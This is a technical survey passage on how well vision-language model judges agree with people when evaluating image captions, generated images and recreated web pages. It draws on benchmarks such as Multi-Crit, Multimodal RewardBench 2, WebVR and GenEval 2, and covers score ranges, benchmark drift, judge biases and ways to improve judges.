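*Multi-Crit* (Xiong, Ge and colleagues, 2025) tests whether judges can follow a named criterion when a different criterion favours the other output. The outputs are texts about images, such as detailed captions. For example, one description of the apple watercolour might be vivid but invent a window, while another is accurate but dull. A good judge should choose the first for expressiveness and the second for factual accuracy.

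The paired answers come from 11 models and are mostly similar in length. Xiong and colleagues discarded pairs on which three strong judges agreed about overall quality. Nine PhD students then compared the remaining pairs on one criterion at a time, with three students per pair. A verdict counted only if all three agreed, or if two agreed and the third called it a tie. The open-ended part of the test has 299 pairs and 1,000 verdicts on five criteria. In 206 of these pairs, one answer won on at least one criterion and the other answer won on another.

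The table shows four percentages for this part. A judge "notices" a conflict if it names different winners for at least two criteria that really conflict. It "resolves" one if both of those verdicts are right.

| Judge | Single verdicts right | All verdicts on a pair right | Conflicts noticed | Conflicts resolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 69.7 | 32.8 | 64.6 | 43.1 |
| GPT-4o | 69.6 | 31.4 | 66.0 | 44.9 |
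| GPT-5 | 68.5 | 29.8 | 62.6 | 38.5 |
| InternVL3.5-38B | 65.1 | 30.4 | 64.1 | 33.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 54.4 | 9.4 | 36.1 | 17.3 |
| UnifiedReward-7B | 55.2 | 18.1 | 16.5 | 8.4 |

o4-mini got every verdict right for only a third of the pairs. That sounds alarming, but it is roughly what its accuracy on single verdicts would produce. Each pair has about 3.3 criteria, and 0.697 to the power of 3.3 is 0.30.

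The last column is more informative. If its errors were independent across criteria, o4-mini would resolve about 49 percent of conflicts (0.697²), but it resolved 43 percent. Conflicting criteria may be harder to judge, or the judge may tend to favour the same answer on every criterion (a halo effect).

UnifiedReward, which was trained on overall preferences, shows this tendency much more clearly. It detected a conflict in 16.5 percent of the pairs whose criteria conflicted, while random guessing would detect one in at least half. It still got all verdicts right more often than Qwen2.5-VL-7B, the model it was trained from, probably because picking the same winner on every criterion works well when the criteria don't conflict.

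No judge was best on every criterion. GPT-5 was right on 75.7 percent of verdicts about invented details but only 58.6 percent of those about expressiveness. GPT-4o was right on 65.8 percent and 76.2 percent, respectively. A developer could therefore use different judges for different criteria. The criteria in this test are broad, and a judge may do better with a specific one such as "gives the number of apples as four".

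### Scores with error bars

Kumar, Tayebati and colleagues (2026), in *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score*, measured how much a judge's score reveals about the score a person would give. They used *conformal prediction*, a method that turns a single score into a range. In its simplest form, it works like this:

1. The judge scores an answer about an image from 1 to 5. The researchers record the probability it assigns to each of the five scores.
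2. They split the answers, which people have already scored, into two halves. On the first half, a small model learns to predict the human score from the five probabilities.
3. They find the error q that 90 percent of these predictions stay within.
4. For a new answer with a predicted score ŷ, the range is ŷ − q to ŷ + q.

If the new answers resemble the earlier ones, the range contains the human score about 90 percent of the time overall, though the rate can differ between kinds of answer. Kumar and colleagues mainly used a more flexible version that estimates the probability of every possible human score, so the width of the range can vary between answers.

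A range of width 4 is useless because it covers the whole scale. Over 5,717 answers, the average width was 2.85 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 3.05 for LLaVA-Critic-7B (a small model trained as a judge) and 3.13 for Phi-4-reasoning-vision-15B. With a width of about 3, a judge's score of 3 means a person might have given anything from 1.5 to 4.5.

The width depends heavily on the material. These are LLaVA-Critic's results for six of the 14 collections:

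| Collection | Width of the range | Pearson correlation with people |
|---|---|---|
| AesBench (beauty of images) | 2.08 | 0.40 |
| WIT (images from Wikipedia) | 2.38 | 0.16 |
| COCO (photographs) | 2.43 | 0.36 |
| ChartQA (charts) | 3.08 | 0.51 |
| DiffusionDB (AI-generated images) | 3.41 | 0.09 |
| InfographicsVQA (infographics) | 3.50 | 0.41 |

Charts had the highest correlation of all 14 collections but a wide range, so the judge ordered the answers fairly well without giving them reliable scores. The paper's title overstates how well the judges rank, though. Across all the material, the three judges' correlations were only 0.30 to 0.46, and LLaVA-Critic could hardly rank at all on DiffusionDB.

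The judges also avoided the ends of the scale. When a person gave an answer a 1, the judges' scores averaged 0.9 to 2.0 points higher, and when a person gave it a 5, they averaged 0.7 to 1.0 points lower. Even a perfect judge would show some of this pattern, because only one person scored each answer and some of the 1s were probably too harsh.

LLaVA-Critic's ranges were much narrower on Polaris, a set of captions that several people had rated. Their average width was 0.68, and the judge's correlation was 0.91. Kumar and colleagues attribute the difference to the simpler task and better labels, but the choice of judge matters too. Phi-4 had a correlation of only 0.13 on the same captions, although it is twice as large as LLaVA-Critic.

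These results are a reason to be careful with rules such as "accept any image that scores at least 4". Comparing two outputs avoids the problem. Yes/no criteria may also avoid it, because they don't require the judge to use a scale. Kumar and colleagues tested only scores.

### The same judges with and without rubrics

In *WebVR* (Dai, Lai and colleagues, 2026), models receive a screen recording of a web page and write code to recreate it. A program then runs the code and records a video of the result. Each task has a rubric of 32 to 248 yes/no criteria about visible details, such as whether an animation starts when the pointer moves over a button. The score is the share of criteria the recreated page meets.

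For 50 tasks, five design experts chose the better of two recreated pages. Dai and colleagues then checked how often three judges agreed with the experts, with and without the rubric:

| Judge | What it received | Without rubric (%) | With rubric (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video | 62 | 68 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Video and code | 58 | 78 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Video | 66 | 84 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | Video and code | 58 | 86 |
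| Kimi-K2.5 | Video | 72 | 86 |
| Kimi-K2.5 | Video and code | 76 | 96 |

The rubric helped every judge. Without it, the judges gave nearly everything high scores, so strong and weak models had similar scores, and the ranking of the models changed. Tang and colleagues had the same problem with their untrained video judge.

The sample is small, so a six-point difference amounts to three pairs. The rubric may have given the judge information as well as structure. Dai and colleagues list only the new page's video and code as the judge's input. If a judge without the rubric never saw the original recording, it could assess whether a page looked good but not whether it was a faithful copy. The rubric comes from a description of the intended page, so it would have told the judge what to look for.

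### Human labels for generated images and edits

*Multimodal RewardBench 2* (Hu, Askari-Hemmat and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed comparison of judges with people for generated images. It is the benchmark on which RubricRM scored 72.0 percent. Hu and colleagues collected images from generators ranging from Stable Diffusion 3.5 to GPT-Image-1 and selected pairs in two steps.

First, nine models compared each pair in both orders, which gave 18 verdicts per pair. Hu and colleagues dropped a pair as too easy if at least 90 percent of its verdicts agreed. Three paid annotators then compared each remaining pair on a seven-step scale, without knowing which generator had made which image. The researchers removed pairs on which the annotators differed by more than four steps, had no clear preference on average, or tied. About half of the pairs remained, 1,000 for each type of task.

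The table gives accuracy in percent for generated images and for edits of existing images:

| Judge | Generated images | Edits |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 74.4 | 74.9 |
| GPT-5 | 70.5 | 73.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70.5 | 71.3 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 64.1 | 67.3 |
| GPT-4o | 60.3 | 65.0 |
| HPSv3 | 60.2 | – |
| PickScore | 58.6 | – |
| CLIPScore | 51.0 | – |

Gemini 3 Pro ranked first when Hu and colleagues updated their paper in January 2026. Its successor, Gemini 3.1 Pro, later scored 78.9 percent on generated images using the criteria from Auto-Rubric as Reward. GPT-4o, which many older benchmarks use as their judge, scores not far above chance.

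The annotators agreed with one another on 95.3 percent of generated images and 96.3 percent of edits, and the best judge agreed with them about 20 points less often. The way pairs were selected exaggerates this gap, because dropping pairs that the models found easy lowers the judges' accuracy and dropping pairs that divided the annotators raises the annotators' agreement with one another.

Even 74.4 percent is too optimistic for training and best-of-N selection. GRPO and best-of-N selection always compare images from the same generator, which tend to differ in smaller ways than images from different generators. Gemini 3 Pro was right on only 70.4 percent of same-generator pairs, compared with 79.7 percent of pairs from two different generators.

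A judge with this level of accuracy can still be useful. When GPT-5 chose the best of eight images from the generator FLUX in a knockout tournament, FLUX's score on GenAI-Bench rose from 73 to 79 percent. Across four kinds of task, judges that did better on the benchmark also chose better outputs, with correlations above 0.8.

### Counting errors instead of asking for preferences

Preference labels mix taste with correctness. To avoid this, Saxon and colleagues built a test in 2024 from 165 prompts, each with 4 to 76 images sorted by their number of errors. If the prompt asks for a boy in a green shirt with some fruit, an image without fruit has one error, and an image with a blue shirt and no fruit has two. A metric should give the second image a lower score. The test never compares an image missing only the fruit with one where only the shirt is wrong, because people could reasonably disagree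 about which is worse.

On a scale where 100 means perfect ordering, DSG's questions scored 79.6 with GPT-4V as the judge, compared with 71.4 for CLIPScore. On mistakes the generators made on their own, rather than ones the researchers planned, the scores were closer, at 73.0 for DSG and 69.3 for CLIPScore. CLIPScore was better at giving clearly different scores to images with different numbers of errors, and it needed roughly a millionth of the computation.

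Results on the same test also depended heavily on the judge. With DSG's questions unchanged, the overall result ranged from 29.5 with a model called Fuyu to 79.6 with GPT-4V, so the whole difference comes from the judges' verdicts. All of these judges are now old, so the comparison with CLIPScore is weak evidence about current ones.

### Evaluators that fall behind

An automatic evaluator can agree with people when it is new and lose that agreement as generators improve. Kamath, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *GenEval 2*, call this *benchmark drift*. They had people check the images that eight generators made for GenEval's 553 prompts, with three annotators per image. The table compares the share of correct images according to GenEval's software and according to people:

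| Generator | GenEval (%) | People (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8 | 42.5 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large | 69.6 | 77.0 |
| FLUX.1-dev | 62.9 | 73.1 |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4 | 92.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 75.4 | 93.1 |

GenEval was accurate to within about three points for the two oldest generators but 17.7 points too low for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image. It scored that generator six points below Qwen-Image, while people rated the two about equally. Papers often report gains of only two or three points on GenEval, much less than its error for Gemini 2.5 Flash Image.

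The errors come from the software rather than the criteria. GenEval finds objects with a detector trained on ordinary photographs and uses CLIP to identify colours. It calculates positions from boxes drawn around the objects, so it can reject a correct picture of a suitcase under a table because the two boxes overlap too much. Such cases become more common as generators make more varied images.

Kamath and colleagues replaced the benchmark with 800 harder prompts, each with 3 to 10 elements to check. A template produces one question per element, so no element goes unchecked. Their scoring method, Soft-TIFA, uses the probability P that the judge assigns to the expected answer instead of a plain yes or no:

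score = mean of P(a₁), …, P(aₙ)

The arithmetic mean estimates how many elements are right. The geometric mean is meant to indicate whether the whole image is right.

Soft-TIFA with the geometric mean had a 94.5 percent chance of scoring a randomly chosen correct image higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one. With the arithmetic mean, the chance was 93.0 percent. It was 91.6 percent for TIFA, which counts plain answers, and 92.4 percent for a single question about the whole prompt. All four methods used Qwen3-VL-8B as the judge. Soft scoring therefore helps a little, and part of its lead over TIFA may come from the template questions.

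Judges that answer separate questions also seem to become outdated more slowly. Kamath and colleagues repeated the test with three generations of Qwen models as judges. When asked a single question about the whole prompt, each judge agreed less with people on output from generators released after it. The decline was smaller when the judge answered one question per element.

Soft-TIFA's scores are still poor estimates of how many images are fully correct. For Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the geometric mean was 44.6 percent, while people found 31.0 percent of images correct in every element. The scoring rule itself can produce such a gap. An image with nine elements at a probability of 0.95 and one at 0.2 has a geometric mean of 0.81, but a person counts it as wrong. The ranking of the generators stayed largely the same, so Soft-TIFA is another evaluator whose rankings are more reliable than its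 scores.

### Biases and blind spots

Position bias, which strongly affected Gemini 3.1 Pro in the test by Tian and colleagues, can also distort a benchmark's results. Hu and colleagues therefore have every judge compare each pair in both orders and count both verdicts. A judge that always picks the first image then scores exactly 50 percent, regardless of how the benchmark orders the images in each pair. This makes the measurement fairer but doesn't remove the judge's bias.

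Judges may also favour outputs from related models. In WebVR, Kimi-K2.5 was the official judge and also came first among the 19 models tested, with 79.1 points to 78.5 for Claude Sonnet 4.6. Kimi-K2.5's judgments agree best with the experts', but even a slight preference for its own style could explain a lead of 0.6 points.

The form of an answer can also mislead a judge. In one part of Multimodal RewardBench 2, some answers to visual puzzles include pictures and others are text only. GPT-5 agreed with people 88 percent of the time when they preferred the answer with pictures, but 39 percent of the time when they preferred the text-only answer. The gap was 18 percentage points for Gemini 3 Pro.

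Judges also differ from people in how much weight they give each quality. In the study by Parthasarathy and colleagues, people's overall choices correlated with every attribute they rated except whether the requested objects were present. The models agreed with people most on that attribute, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall choices depended strongly on it. A judge can therefore assess the objects correctly and still choose a different image than people would.

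Judges make other errors because they perceive visual details poorly. They have trouble with counting, and may also have trouble with small text. In the study by Kumar and colleagues, infographics, which combine dense lettering with diagrams, had the widest ranges for all three judges. But the questions about infographics also require reasoning, so the lettering may not be the main problem.

To test anatomy separately, Parthasarathy and colleagues rendered a 3D model of the human body in 50,000 poses, half of them with joints in abnormal positions. People could easily tell normal poses from abnormal ones, but the models were much worse at it. In ordinary generated images, however, GPT-4o agreed with people slightly less on style (kappa 0.11) and visual artifacts (0.12) than on anatomy (0.15), and more on objects (0.23).

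### Remedies and their effects

Asking the same judge several times and taking the majority verdict helps some judges a little. Hu and colleagues collected nine verdicts per pair and found gains of about one percentage point for GPT and Gemini models and none for Qwen3-VL. In Multi-Crit, repeated verdicts raised the share of pairs on which o4-mini judged every criterion correctly from 32.8 to 37.1 percent, but most other judges showed no consistent gain.

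Combining different judges can widen the score ranges. When Kumar and colleagues combined the score probabilities of all three judges, the average range was 3.14 points wide, compared with 2.85 for Gemini alone. They think the weaker judges added more noise than information. Calibrating easy, medium and hard tasks separately worked better. It narrowed the ranges for easy tasks from 3.55 to 2.96 points, after rounding to whole scores, and made the ranges for hard tasks slightly wider but more reliable.

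Training on human preferences helps a judge choose the better image but does not necessarily help it apply criteria. On generated images in Multimodal RewardBench 2, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 50.4 percent, while UnifiedReward and HPSv3, two judges made by training it on human preferences, scored about 60 percent. Qwen3-VL-32B, a newer and larger model without such training, scored 64.1 percent. In Multi-Crit, Xiong and colleagues found that such training mainly improved judges' ability to check whether a text refers to what is visible, and did not consistently improve their performance on other criteria. They suggest training on separate human verdicts for each criterion.

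A second judge can help detect whether a generator has learned the quirks of the first. *Distill the Correction, Not the Rewrite* (2026) scores images for GenEval 2 with the official judge, Qwen3-VL-8B, and again with InternVL3.5-38B, using the same questions. If a generator's scores improve with only one judge, the improvement is suspect. Comparing the judges can't reveal that a question is wrong, because both answer it.

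### Where people disagree

People disagree even on simple questions. When Kamath and colleagues asked whether an image matched a short GenEval prompt, all three annotators gave the same answer 85.1 percent of the time. In Multi-Crit, the student annotators' average kappa was 0.72 for open-ended answers and 0.81 for reasoning problems, where correctness is easier to check.

A judge's agreement with people also depends on who the annotators are. Parthasarathy and colleagues had college students repeat some of the AI researchers' comparisons. The kappa between the two groups ranged from 0.34 to 0.70, depending on the attribute, so a judge that matched the researchers perfectly would often have disagreed with the students.

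This disagreement limits the accuracy that any judge can reach. Suppose each annotator agrees with the majority view 85 percent of the time. A judge that always matches the majority view would score only 85 percent against one annotator's labels, but 94 percent against the majority vote of three independent annotators. A judge's accuracy is therefore hard to interpret unless we know how many people labeled each item.

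Judges also tend to do worst on the criteria people agree on least. Across nine of their ten criteria, Xiong and colleagues found a correlation of 0.73 between how much annotators agreed on a criterion and how accurately the best closed model judged it. For open models the correlation was 0.36, too weak to rule out chance with so few criteria. When people disagree about a criterion such as "the image is elegant", a developer can make it more specific or collect labels from the people who will use the images, since a stronger judge wouldn't settle whose taste should count.
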